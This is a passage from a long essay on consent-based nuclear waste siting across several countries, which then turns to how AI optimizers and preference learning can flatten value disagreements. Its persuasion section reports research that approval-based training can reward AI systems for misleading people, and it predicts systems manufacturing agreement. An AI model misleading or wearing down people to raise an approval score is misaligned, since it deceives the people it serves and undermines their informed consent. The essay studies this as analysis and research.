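However, the site Congress picked had also come first in the department's own 1986 ranking. People can say that politics merely confirmed the analysis or that the analysis gave Congress an excuse, depending on whether they trust the analysis. The record doesn't show which is right, because Yucca Mountain was the cheapest site and was also in a politically weak state.

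Politics also ended the project. Harry Reid, one of Nevada's two junior senators in 1987, became Senate majority leader twenty years later and used the position to cut off its funding. If Nevada had stayed politically weak, the waste might be in the mountain by now, with the questions about fairness and sovereignty still unanswered. A government that treats a dispute over values as a technical problem can apparently still build what it wants if its opponents never gain the power to stop it.

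## Do siting programmes that ask for local consent do better?

Congress overruled Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain, and Nevada's politicians later stopped the project. Several governments have instead tried consent-based siting, in which they choose a site only if the host community agrees, and the community can withdraw up to a set point. Officials therefore have to ask early whether the people who would live near the waste will accept it. This approach has led to some of the world's most advanced repositories, but it has also failed outright in several countries.

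### Two filters

The officials who reviewed the American programme for President Carter in 1979 thought of siting as passing places through two filters. The technical filter removes places with unsuitable rock, fast-moving groundwater or earthquakes. The social filter removes places whose people or governments won't accept a repository. According to *Consent-Based Siting* (Metlay, 2013), the officials expected to find equally suitable sites whichever filter they applied first.

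That would follow if a district's willingness were independent of its rock. Suppose 40 of a country's 100 districts have suitable rock, and each district has a 5 per cent chance of being willing. On average, two districts will meet both conditions, whichever is checked first. The chance that none will is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent.

But the order affects what can go wrong. A government that begins with geology may spend years finding good sites and then discover that every community there refuses. If it begins by asking for volunteers, Metlay warns, none may have suitable rock. Or only one community may volunteer, and engineers may come under pressure to accept a weaker design rather than lose that community.

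The order of technical screening and local consent can also change people's answers. Residents who learn that experts have already picked their district may feel that the real decision is over. If a council volunteers before the screening, it has to decide without knowing whether its rock is suitable.

### Twenty-four attempts in ten countries

The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Designing a Process for Selecting a Site for a Deep-Mined, Geologic Repository* (2015) compares 24 siting efforts in ten countries over about half a century. Congress created the board in 1987 to check the Department of Energy's technical work. The board's staff reconstructed each effort from official publications, internal memoranda, scholarship and interviews, and warned that official records don't always describe events candidly.

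In 2015 the board considered six national programmes to be on track. Finland, France, Sweden and the United States had each chosen a site. Every country except Finland had suffered a major breakdown, lasting from two years to several decades. The board concluded that the social filter is at least as hard to pass as the technical one. In Canada, for example, 22 communities expressed interest in hosting a repository and 21 passed the first technical screening. The board also concluded that asking for consent can lead to a site but doesn't guarantee one.

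The board did not calculate whether consent improves the odds, but its list of outcomes allows a rough count. The board describes seven of the 24 efforts as searches for a volunteer community. Four of the others were successive stages of the search that ended at Yucca Mountain. Counting those four as one is fairer and leaves 14 efforts in the second group. The table adds Canada's choice of a site in 2024.

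| | Efforts | Site chosen or still on course | Ended or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought a volunteer community | 7 | 4 (Canada, Finland, France, Sweden) | 3 (Britain, Japan, France's search for granite) |
| Did not | 14 | 3 (China, Switzerland, New Mexico) | 11 |

Programmes that asked for consent did better, at four out of seven against three out of 14. The gap widens if New Mexico moves to the first row, since leaders of a nearby town invited the project. But this is weak evidence that consent caused the difference. Sweden and France turned to volunteers only after an earlier search had collapsed, so their second attempts also benefited from better science and the memory of the first. The places that agreed were also unusual, since many already had a nuclear plant or badly needed jobs.

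Metlay had made a similar complaint two years earlier. In 2012 a presidential commission had recommended that the United States adopt consent-based siting, citing Finland, France, Spain, Sweden and New Mexico. He replied that the evidence was "less clear and more ambiguous" than the commission maintained. He thought France might be an exception. A 1991 law had required studies of two underground laboratories, one in clay and one in granite, and communities volunteered for both. Reviewers then rejected the granite site because it was too difficult to evaluate. The government identified suitable granite in 16 other departments, but news that its envoys were coming caused an outcry almost everywhere. No one volunteered, so the waste agency had to compare the clay site with a hypothetical granite one.

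French communities have a say only at the start, because authority passes to parliament once they have volunteered for a laboratory. Parliament chose the clay site, near Bure in eastern France, in 2006. Owens (2026) reported in *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle*, published in *Nature* in August, that France was still seeking regulatory approval for the repository. The procedure includes a public inquiry, at which residents may comment on the repository but cannot refuse it.

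Metlay wrote that a process that ignores a host community's views and values is unlikely to succeed, so he was not defending the older approach. He was on the staff of the Review Board when it made its comparison, so his work and the Board's are not independent evidence.

### Communities that agreed

Sweden's nuclear industry owns SKB, the company responsible for the country's nuclear waste. In the early 1980s SKB drilled test holes across the country to find good rock, and met widespread local protests. It gave this up and in 1992 wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities, asking whether any of them would allow a feasibility study. Municipalities could withdraw at any time, and Swedish law gave them a near-absolute veto over a repository. Two in the north showed interest, but their voters said no in referendums and SKB left. It then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities, and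 eventually focused on two of them, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, where it established a long-term presence.

Because SKB had two willing hosts, it could choose between them on geology. The Review Board reports that the projected risk at the site near Oskarshamn exceeded the legal standard over 100,000 years, so SKB's choice of Östhammar in 2009 caused little controversy. The government approved the repository in 2022, and SKB expects to bury the first waste in the 2030s, about forty years after it wrote the letter.

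Finland reached the same point sooner and with much less discussion. Its waste company, Posiva, talked informally with political and industrial leaders and made no great effort to involve the public. None of the four communities it studied in detail objected. Two of them had nuclear plants, whose property taxes paid for a large part of the municipal budget. Posiva chose one of them, Eurajoki, and applied for a construction licence in December 2012, exactly as scheduled in the 1970s. The repository lies 430 metres down and will hold about 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel. It was not yet operating in August 2026, but Owens reported that it was expected to open later that year.

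The Finnish case suggests that public participation may not be what makes consent-based siting work. Finnish law gives the municipality a veto that the national government can't override, and the Review Board adds that Posiva kept people's trust by not exploiting its strong bargaining position. A right to refuse that people believe is real may matter more than the number of meetings. Finland's experience can't prove this, because the people of Eurajoki also knew the nuclear industry well and depended on the tax revenue it brought.

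The clearest official finding that good engineering had not solved the problem comes from Canada. A federal panel under Blair Seaborn spent much of the 1990s reviewing a plan to bury nuclear waste in the hard rock of the Canadian Shield. In 1998 it concluded that the plan's safety had, on balance, been adequately shown for a design at that stage, but that the plan lacked broad public support. In 2002 Parliament passed a law that created the Nuclear Waste Management Organization and required it to work out an approach with the public. The organization ran surveys, focus groups and dialogues across the country, with particular attention to Indigenous peoples, before it began to look for a site. Metlay said this effort was probably the "gold standard".

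In November 2024 the organization chose a site in north-western Ontario, where it expects to open the repository around 2040. The two hosts, the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and the town of Ignace, had both agreed. In Ignace, 77 per cent of those who took part in a community vote were in favour. But the 14-year search for a willing community did not settle who belonged to that community. The site is well outside Ignace, and another First Nation in the area, Eagle Lake, went to court because the organization had not recognised it as a host.

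### Communities that refused

Britain copied much of this approach, with a different result. In 2008 the government invited communities to discuss hosting a repository and promised they could withdraw until late in the process. Only local authorities in Cumbria, in north-west England, came forward. Most of the country's dangerous waste is already there, at the Sellafield nuclear complex. Seventeen organisations formed a partnership, which three environmental groups refused to join. Geologists ruled out about a quarter of west Cumbria but thought the remaining 1,890 square kilometres might contain a suitable site.

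After nearly three years of open discussion, the local authorities voted in January 2013 on whether to start looking for specific sites. The boroughs of Copeland and Allerdale voted heavily in favour, but the county council voted against. The rules required both levels to agree, so the search ended. Metlay lists several likely reasons. Nobody could tell the councillors where the repository might go, which is the risk of asking for consent before studying the geology. Some councillors also doubted that the government would really let them withdraw later, and the east of the county depends on tourism. Cumbria was also the only volunteer, and *Nuclear decay?*, a University of Birmingham commentary from the same year, observed that Britain had soon been left with one candidate and then with none.

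The government later restarted the siting process. The South Copeland GDF Community Partnership, one of four local groups that have considered a repository under the new rules, says construction can begin only after a "test of public support". The waste agency dropped one of the four areas, Allerdale, because it had too little suitable rock, and Lincolnshire County Council withdrew from the process in another. That leaves two areas, both again in Cumbria. In July 2026 environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership, according to *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) in the Carlisle *News & Star*.

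In the remaining areas, some people are now impatient with the government. The agency recommended in May 2026 which area or areas should proceed to deep drilling, but by late November ministers had neither published the recommendation nor acted on it. Cooper (2026), in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*, a report for the BBC, quotes a local councillor who was frightened that the community would "get frustrated and walk away". The project may cost £20 billion to £53 billion, and choosing a site could take 10 to 15 years. People can withdraw their consent while they wait, so the government can lose a willing host through delay alone.

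Japan asked for an even smaller commitment, but for years almost no municipalities volunteered. In 2002 its waste organisation invited all 3,239 municipalities to volunteer for a study of the existing geological literature, which would involve no drilling. Only the mayor of Toyo, a small town in the south-west, applied. Residents and the governors of nearby prefectures objected, and the mayor lost the next election heavily. The government then moved technical screening to an earlier stage, and in 2017 published a map of the areas that looked geologically promising. Two municipalities on the northern island of Hokkaido accepted a literature study in 2020, and a third, in the south, did so in 2024. Each could receive up to 2 billion yen for taking part. Hokkaido's governor has said he opposes moving to the next stage, which includes drilling.

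### Whose consent counts?

In several of these disputes the people nearest the site agreed and a larger community around them did not.

| Project | Who agreed | Who refused or set limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, United States | Nye County | State of Nevada | Congress stopped paying for it |
| Cumbria, England, 2013 | Two boroughs | County council | Search ended |
| Wellenberg, Switzerland | Local authorities | Voters of the canton, twice | Developer gave up |
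| Holtec fuel store, New Mexico, 2025 | Local backers | State of New Mexico | Company gave up |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | Town of Carlsbad | State of New Mexico | Opened in 1999 |

Geologists cannot determine which community's consent matters. A borough council can argue that its residents would bear the risk, while a county can argue that an accident, or just the fear of one, would damage farms and hotels well beyond the borough. A government has to decide whose consent it needs before it asks for it. If it chooses a small area because it expects people there to agree, neighbours can fairly object that it chose the voters to get the result it wanted.

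In 1995 and again in 2002, voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden rejected a store for the less radioactive kinds of waste at Wellenberg. The federal government responded by taking away the cantons' power to refuse a site. Under a plan adopted in 2008, engineers choose regions on safety grounds, and the cantons give advice and can influence where the surface buildings go. The Federal Council makes the decision, which can be put to a national vote. The Swiss have since selected a site in clay and are seeking approval for it.

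The Swiss programme is the best evidence that a democracy can make progress without local consent, though it isn't finished. A national vote gives the host region little protection, because people in other regions who don't want the waste can vote too. Nevada faced the same problem in Congress. The Swiss may also accept the result more readily because they are used to settling disputes by referendum. The Review Board thinks that a siting process has to fit the way a country usually shares power, and points out that Swedish and Finnish municipalities had strong powers long before anyone proposed a repository.

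The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico shows how a divided community can still reach an arrangement. Carlsbad's potash mines were in decline in the early 1970s, and the town's leaders lobbied for the plant, which would hold nuclear weapons production waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The state was more cautious. Its own group of scientists had no authority over the Department of Energy but persuaded it to change its plans, and the state repeatedly went to court. In 1992 Congress banned spent fuel and high-level waste from the plant, as the state had insisted. The plant opened in 1999.

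New Mexico's government therefore never had to choose between accepting everything and refusing everything, and it is still bargaining. In 2026 it sought changes that would give priority to waste from within the state, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New Mexico comes after DOE again on WIPP waste*. The town and the state still disagree. An article reprinted by the Energy Communities Alliance, a group of local governments near nuclear weapons sites, describes Carlsbad's leaders as infuriated by the state's stance. They had hoped for more nuclear business, including a private store for spent fuel nearby. Holtec, the company behind the store, had a federal licence and local partners, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling had strengthened its legal position. It cancelled the project that October and blamed the state's opposition, according to Axios' *Holtec abandons plans for private New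 Mexico nuclear waste site* (2025).

### When the government offers money

Offering residents compensation reduced their support for a local site in a Swiss survey, although an economist might expect payment to win consent. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of central Switzerland, where Wellenberg was a candidate site, for *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They asked whether residents would accept the store in their own community, and about 51 per cent said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident about $2,200, $4,400 or $6,500 a year, with the amount varying by respondent. Support fell to about 25 per cent.

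When the researchers raised the offer by a third or a half, only one person who had refused changed their mind, which suggests that the others were not holding out for more money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Someone may accept a waste site because the country needs one, but feel insulted when offered money to accept it. In a second survey, of 206 people in north-eastern Switzerland, support fell from 41 to 27 per cent when compensation was offered.

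The questions were hypothetical, and the same people answered with and without the offer of money, so some may have wanted to show the interviewer that they could not be bought. In a real vote in 1994, however, the residents of Wolfenschiessen, the village at Wellenberg, approved the store after the developer had agreed to pay the community. The rest of the canton rejected it a year later. The payment was for the whole village and was part of an agreement that its own council had negotiated, which may be easier to accept than a personal payment from parliament.

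Later surveys suggest that the effect of money depends on the facility. Hank Jenkins-Smith and Howard Kunreuther (2001) asked Americans about a landfill, a prison, an incinerator and a nuclear waste repository. Benefits won less support for the repository than for facilities people feared less, and safety measures that gave local people some control helped more. In a Swiss study by Pius Krütli and colleagues (2012), respondents cared more about a fair process than about how the burdens and benefits were shared. Neither study repeated the 1993 interviews exactly, so the finding that an offer can halve support still depends mainly on the original survey.

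A 1980 Massachusetts law required developers of treatment plants for hazardous chemical waste to negotiate compensation with the host town, but more than a decade later no one had built a plant under it. In *Coping with Intractable Controversies* (1995), Hisschemöller and Hoppe used hazardous waste as a case and argued that officials solve the wrong problem when they treat a dispute like this as a conflict of interests that money can settle.

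Yet money mattered in Carlsbad and Eurajoki. Both places got jobs or taxes from an industry they already knew or had gone looking for. SKB made an unusual agreement with Oskarshamn and Östhammar to support local development worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters of that was to go to the town that did not get the repository, so the agreement is hard to describe as a bribe for taking the waste.

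Payment also affects how much weight a community's consent should carry. The Review Board found that waste agencies tend to search in poor areas and around existing nuclear sites. A town that has lost its mines may consent freely in the legal sense and still feel it has no real alternative. Its agreement shows that it accepts the terms, but people elsewhere can still ask whether it is fair for waste to keep ending up in places that need the money.

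### The American offer of 2026

The United States is now making the largest offer of this kind. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would combine waste disposal with industries such as fuel manufacturing and reprocessing. Officials told reporters they wanted a permanent solution for the waste, according to E&E News' *After 16 years, DOE resumes search for nuclear waste solution*. The department says the campuses could attract up to $50 billion in investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs.

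Twenty-six states showed some interest. In July, Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah signed non-binding agreements to explore the idea, the Associated Press reported in *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help developing nuclear energy* (2026). States that want to go further will sign hosting agreements later. An adviser to a pro-nuclear group told the news agency that with such a package, "you're getting the consent of that community". However, the signatories so far are state governments. The programme's web page, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses*, describes the arrangement as a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the states.

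West Virginia joined the programme as the sixth state in September. Its energy office had offered four sites without consulting residents or local officials, although its application called community support "foundational". One site was an old quarry near Harpers Ferry that is popular with bungee jumpers. Residents found out when the *Charleston Gazette-Mail* obtained the application through a public records request. The president of the county commission told the *Washington Post* that he had thought the proposal was a joke (*State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out*, 2026). One critic said that the quarry's porous limestone was particularly unsuitable for toxic material and that half the property was under water.

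Governor Patrick Morrisey first dismissed the newspaper's report as "fake news". After he said that the state would not be a dumping ground, his administration withdrew it from consideration on 30 September, according to the News and Sentinel's *W.Va. backs out of consideration for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus* (2026). If the critic was right about the limestone, the state had proposed a site that would have failed both filters.

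The other five states have not yet shown whom they will ask for consent. Utah's government once helped block a private plan to store spent fuel on the Goshute reservation, even though the tribe's leaders had agreed to it. Now the state itself has volunteered, and the counties and tribes near any site it proposes may want the same power to refuse.

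## How could an AI optimizer repeat the error at scale?

People can change the question halfway through, as Sweden's waste company did when protests made it stop drilling and look for willing hosts. An optimizer searches for the option that scores best on an objective function, a formula whose value it tries to maximize or minimize. The formula has to exist before the search can start, and improving the search won't correct a mistake in the formula.

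Many problems can be treated as technical ones. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, gives the example of turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy. The aim is clear and anyone can measure success. She applies Hisschemöller and Hoppe's four problem types to AI and argues that trouble starts when people use the same methods where the aims are contested. For example, she writes that most of the models governments use to link the climate to the economy combine contested values into one fixed objective and return a single expected path.

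### How a value drops out of the formula

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes several ways designers mishandle a value when they turn a decision into an optimization. The simplest is to leave the value out. A shirt company that minimizes the cost of its cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, because the formula has no term for them. The formula is the same whether the designer forgot the workers or ignored them on purpose.

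Designers can also turn a value into a constraint, a rule that every acceptable option must satisfy. Suppose a city requires that 20 per cent of the flats in a new 200-flat tower have controlled rents. If each controlled flat reduces the profit, a developer who maximizes profit will include exactly 40. The constraint rules out 39 but gives the developer no reason to include 41. Residents may have disagreed about whether the tower should have 10 such flats or 150, and whoever chose 20 per cent decided the question before the optimizer ran.

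The remaining option is to put the value into the objective and trade it off against others. Car companies advertise safety as their highest aim, but Laufer and colleagues point out that the safest car would stay parked. A usable design needs a rate for trading safety against speed, comfort and profit. Even if nobody has agreed on that rate, a programmer has to enter a number and may choose one that makes the calculation easy.

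Treating a value as a constraint rather than an objective can also change the result. A private bus company might maximize profit while meeting a minimum level of service in poor districts. A public agency might maximize access while staying within a budget. Both formulas include access and money, but they could produce very different bus maps. If a value appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, the result can satisfy it only by luck.

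### Learning the objective from people

Developers could avoid writing the formula themselves by learning it from the public. They already train chatbots in roughly this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developers use those choices to fit a reward model that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

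Suppose that 1,000 people compare two plans for a town centre, and 600 prefer plan A while 400 prefer plan B. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

For the modeled probability that a person prefers A to B to equal 0.6, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. An optimizer that maximizes the score then picks A every time. The 400 people who wanted B made the gap smaller but did not affect the choice.

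In practice, developers also penalize a chatbot for drifting too far from how it behaved before this training. Suppose it recommended A and B equally often at first. One penalty setting would lead it to recommend A 60 per cent of the time, and a penalty a tenth as strong would raise that to 98 per cent. How much of the minority's view survives therefore depends on a technical setting that developers probably choose for other reasons.

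The same 600 and 400 could come from a town where everybody slightly favours A but answers carelessly, so that each person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. The model would fit the same gap of 0.41. Always picking A would be right in that town, since everyone prefers it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a single set of preferences observed with noise. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) complain in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that developers consequently model differences among evaluators as noise. This builds a type III error into the statistical method, because it treats a value disagreement as knowledge uncertainty.

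Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two towns. In the divided town all 1,000 people would repeat their answer, while in the careless one only about 52 per cent would (0.6² + 0.4²). But developers can't do this check if they pooled the answers without recording who gave them. The check also wouldn't reveal everything about how people differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey of preference learning, reports a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify the different types of people who made them, and that researchers would need rankings of at least three answers.

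With more than two options, the pooled scores behave like a voting system. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the standard method, given enough data on every pair, ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green.

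| | Preferred to red by | Preferred to green by | Preferred to blue by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would beat red three to two. So whoever draws up the list of options can change the winner, just as a ministry can by leaving an option out of a study.

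Engineers could choose a different voting rule. The loss function is the formula that measures how badly the scores fit people's choices. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that different loss functions correspond to different voting rules, so an engineer who adopts the usual loss function has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a rule that would pick blue, so a better rule can correct who wins. But in the divided town, their rule would pick plan A every time because A has a majority, and the 400 people who prefer B would still get nothing.

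Pairwise choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose that 80 users each lose 1 point of satisfaction by reading about the grant and 20 users each gain 50. Mentioning it would add a net 920 points, but the comparisons record only 80 votes against 20. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons, however many it has. They also proved that the standard method ranks options correctly if people's differences follow the same pattern for every option, which they don't in the Pell Grant case.

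Theorists disagree about how much satisfaction users could lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the fitted model as serving a "mythical" user and calculate how badly real users could fare in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, and people are consistent enough to choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time, their bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average satisfaction. The standard method can do far worse. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reaches a milder conclusion. The standard method can come close to the best average when the answers people compare resemble those the chatbot gave before this training. When they don't, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

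If the milder result holds in practice, diverse preferences alone will not usually ruin a chatbot's average usefulness. But both papers measure success by that average. A higher average doesn't address the objection of a resident who denies that the state may impose a waste store on the district, and anyone who decides by averaging has already rejected that objection.

### What one shared system adds

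Suppose 1,000 councils each have to choose between plans like A and B. On their own, 600 would choose A and 400 would choose B. If they all buy the same system, trained on everyone's combined preferences, all 1,000 get A. The 400 get a plan they would have rejected, even though B was available and nobody else needed them to give it up.

A shared system also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose any formula has a 10 per cent chance of leaving out something important. If 1,000 councils each write their own, about 100 will make the mistake, and their residents can look at the other 900 and ask why things are better there. If all of them use one formula, there is a 10 per cent chance that they all make the mistake. The expected number is still 100, but if the shared formula is wrong, residents have no unaffected council to compare theirs with.

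Computer scientists call this dependence on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it formally in 2021. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result. Decision makers who adopt the same algorithm all make the same errors, which can leave everyone worse off even if that algorithm beats every alternative they have. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes later work that measured how often systems built on shared components exclude the same individuals.

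Raghavan has since co-written a careful reply to this worry, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan imagine 90 firms that each hire one person from the same 100 applicants. Ten applicants will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, so monoculture changes who is excluded but not how many. They concede that a variety of algorithms gathers more information and gives unfamiliar candidates more of a chance, although in principle one system could combine them all. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove.

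The argument about inspection applies to the councils, though the argument about jobs doesn't, because plan B isn't scarce. If the owner of the shared formula lets critics inspect it, a critic who finds a missing value has found it for all 1,000 councils, and the owner can correct it everywhere. That is an advantage over having separate errors in 1,000 planning offices.

Much also depends on what people delegate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants seemed to be standardizing the style of programmers' code, while the programmers' approaches to problems stayed diverse. Its author expects approaches to converge more when people delegate the strategy itself. A council is more likely to lose plan B as an option if it asks a system which plan to adopt than if it uses the system to draft its minutes.

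Uniform choices may not last if the surroundings respond to them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* studied AI agents in a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the agents did. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long they stayed that way depended on the market's institutions. In public policy, protest provides some of the feedback that prices provide in a market. The Swedes who objected to test drilling showed the waste company that it was asking the wrong question.

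An optimizer can respond to protest only if its formula has a term for it. If that term is the cost of delay, the optimizer may reduce it by moving the project to people who are less able to protest. If a system makes separate decisions about individuals, such as permits or benefit claims, the people who lose may never find out about one another. Speed could also make protest harder. Critics of the American waste programme had time to comment on its draft reports, but a system might write 1,000 town plans in an afternoon, and volunteers would have to respond to each one in their spare time. These points are inferred from how such systems work, and none of the monoculture studies measured what happens to protest.

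Identical results can also look impartial. A mayor defending plan A can say that 999 other towns received the same recommendation, but all of those recommendations came from one formula and count as one opinion. Laufer and colleagues point out that a designer can make any decision "optimal" by choosing a suitable objective and a short enough list of options. For example, replacing "minimize" with "maximize" makes the worst plan optimal. A mayor who tells residents that the matter is closed because the system found the optimum is engaging in technocratic closure, and 1,000 mayors can do this on the same day if they use the same system.

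### Why a more capable optimizer can do worse

The three waste sites show how improving the search without improving the objective can harm residents. The ministry's formula weights safety at 0.45, cost at 0.55 and fairness at 0. Under it, a weak optimizer picks site A, which scores 84.5. A stronger one also finds site D, which scores 85 and suits both the taxpayers and the residents. An even stronger one finds a new site, E, which scores 95.3, with 92 for safety, 98 for low cost and 0 for fairness. By the residents' own weights, though, E scores only 46.6, compared with 85 for D and 54 for A. The extra search first helped the residents by accident and then harmed them, because the formula gives fairness no weight and so ranks E above D.

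Measurement errors have caused a similar problem in finance. Investors who used a well-known method to choose the best mix of shares found that it did worse than human judgement, and even worse than buying equal amounts of everything. As Laufer and colleagues explain, the method favoured the assets whose returns analysts had overestimated the most, because those looked best. The more thoroughly an optimizer searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to find places where the score is wrong.

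A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help either. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies the case where developers train a model on several written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding toxic language, and treats each principle as a voter. Earlier researchers had shown that a simple reward model can score one answer above another even when every principle ranks it lower. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that this can still happen with much more flexible models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width. Fitting gives the most weight to comparisons that are common or involve large differences, so it may override a small preference that every voter shares.

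Assuming idealized, evenly spread data rules the problem out for the simplest reward models, which suggests that developers should pay attention to what they ask people to compare. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in real chatbots. It still gives developers reason not to expect a bigger model to fix a bad way of combining preferences, because the combined score can go wrong even where the voters agree.

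### Persuading people instead of changing the plan

If a formula rewards public agreement, an optimizer can raise its score either by finding a plan that more people like or by persuading more people to like its existing plan. Until recently, persuasion was slow because it needed canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with members of the public, professional canvassers and champion debaters. People discussed a British policy by text and rated their agreement before and after. Among those who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

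In the divided town, a rate of 48 per cent would turn 192 of plan B's 400 supporters into supporters of plan A. Support for plan A would rise from 60 to about 79 per cent without any change to the plan. This is only an illustration, because the people in the experiment had less at stake than residents do.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The total number of claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. So the extra agreement does not necessarily mean that the town understood the plan better.

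Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion in general, but less so about irreversible decisions. If a community's consent to a waste store becomes binding on a certain day, a change of mind only has to last until then.

Persuasion isn't wrong in itself, since people can change their minds for good reasons. But a formula that rewards agreement gives the same credit for a resident who has learnt something as for one who has been worn down by 37 claims. The data would look the same whether residents really agreed on plan A or a system had talked them into it.

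Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI systems can persuade people when told to, but didn't test whether an optimizer with some other task would try to persuade people on its own. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can push in that direction. *RLHS* (2025) reports that training on people's immediate approval can reward a system for misleading them, because they rate it before they find out how things turned out. None of these studies shows a system manufacturing consent to a disputed public project, so that remains a prediction.

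### Could the system ask?

One reply is that this describes a crude optimizer, whereas a capable language model can recognise that people disagree about town plans, explain both sides and ask what to do. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, gives a reason to take this reply seriously. He compares an AI system to a mechanic or an estate agent acting for a client, and argues that problems between agent and client arise mainly because one of them lacks information. He considers language necessary for reliably matching a system's objective to human values because it is the best means people have of supplying that information.

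Asking can be worth a lot when the missing information is what one person wants. Suppose an official is equally likely to have a fairness weight of 0.1 or 0.5, and safety has a weight of 0.45. The official would value site A at 78.5 and site B at 66.5 if the fairness weight is 0.1, and A at 54.5 and B at 78.5 if it is 0.5. Without asking, the system should choose B, which is worth 72.5 on average. If it asks, it can choose the better site in either case and get 78.5, so asking is worth 6 points. But if the taxpayers' weight is 0.1 and the residents' is 0.5, the system can get honest, accurate answers from both groups, and the answers still won't determine which weight to use. LaCroix's argument covers missing information, but this is a conflict between the people the system is supposed to serve.

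The reply works only if the system first detects that a question is contested. A system that relies on the pooled gap of 0.41 has no reason to collect another answer, since it is very unlikely to change the system's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that developers can do better by training models to give each answer a range of scores instead of one, then measuring how much of the variation the answers themselves explain. With one type of model, the figure was 0.89 when people had judged only helpfulness and 0.77 when they had judged only harmlessness, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without labels. The method had detected a conflict in the data, but careless raters can also lower the figure. A low value therefore doesn't prove that people disagree about values, but it is a reason to ask them.

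Training must also not discourage the system from asking people to make the choice. People who rate answers may prefer a confident recommendation to being told that the choice is theirs, and a system trained on their ratings would then learn to recommend instead of asking. The system also has to ask neutrally, which is hard to expect if its score rises when people agree with it and it argues better than a champion debater.

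Finally, someone with the authority to answer has to be present and able to change the objective or stop the project. That person may not be the customer. If West Virginia's energy office had used such a system to prepare its offer of nuclear sites, the system could have asked the office about every disputed value and received prompt answers, and the people living near the quarry at Harpers Ferry would still have heard nothing about it.

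## Have algorithms already in use made this error?

Public authorities applied algorithms to contested questions well before they had language models. Three well-known cases are a plan for school start times in Boston, the grades England gave its students after ministers cancelled exams in 2020, and COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The software was only part of the problem in each case, although critics blamed the algorithm.

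### Boston's school start times

Researchers who recommended later high school starts had thought the change was less likely to be "politically controversial" than other reforms, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*. Teenagers' body clocks keep them awake late, and American paediatricians advise against starting their school day before 8:30.

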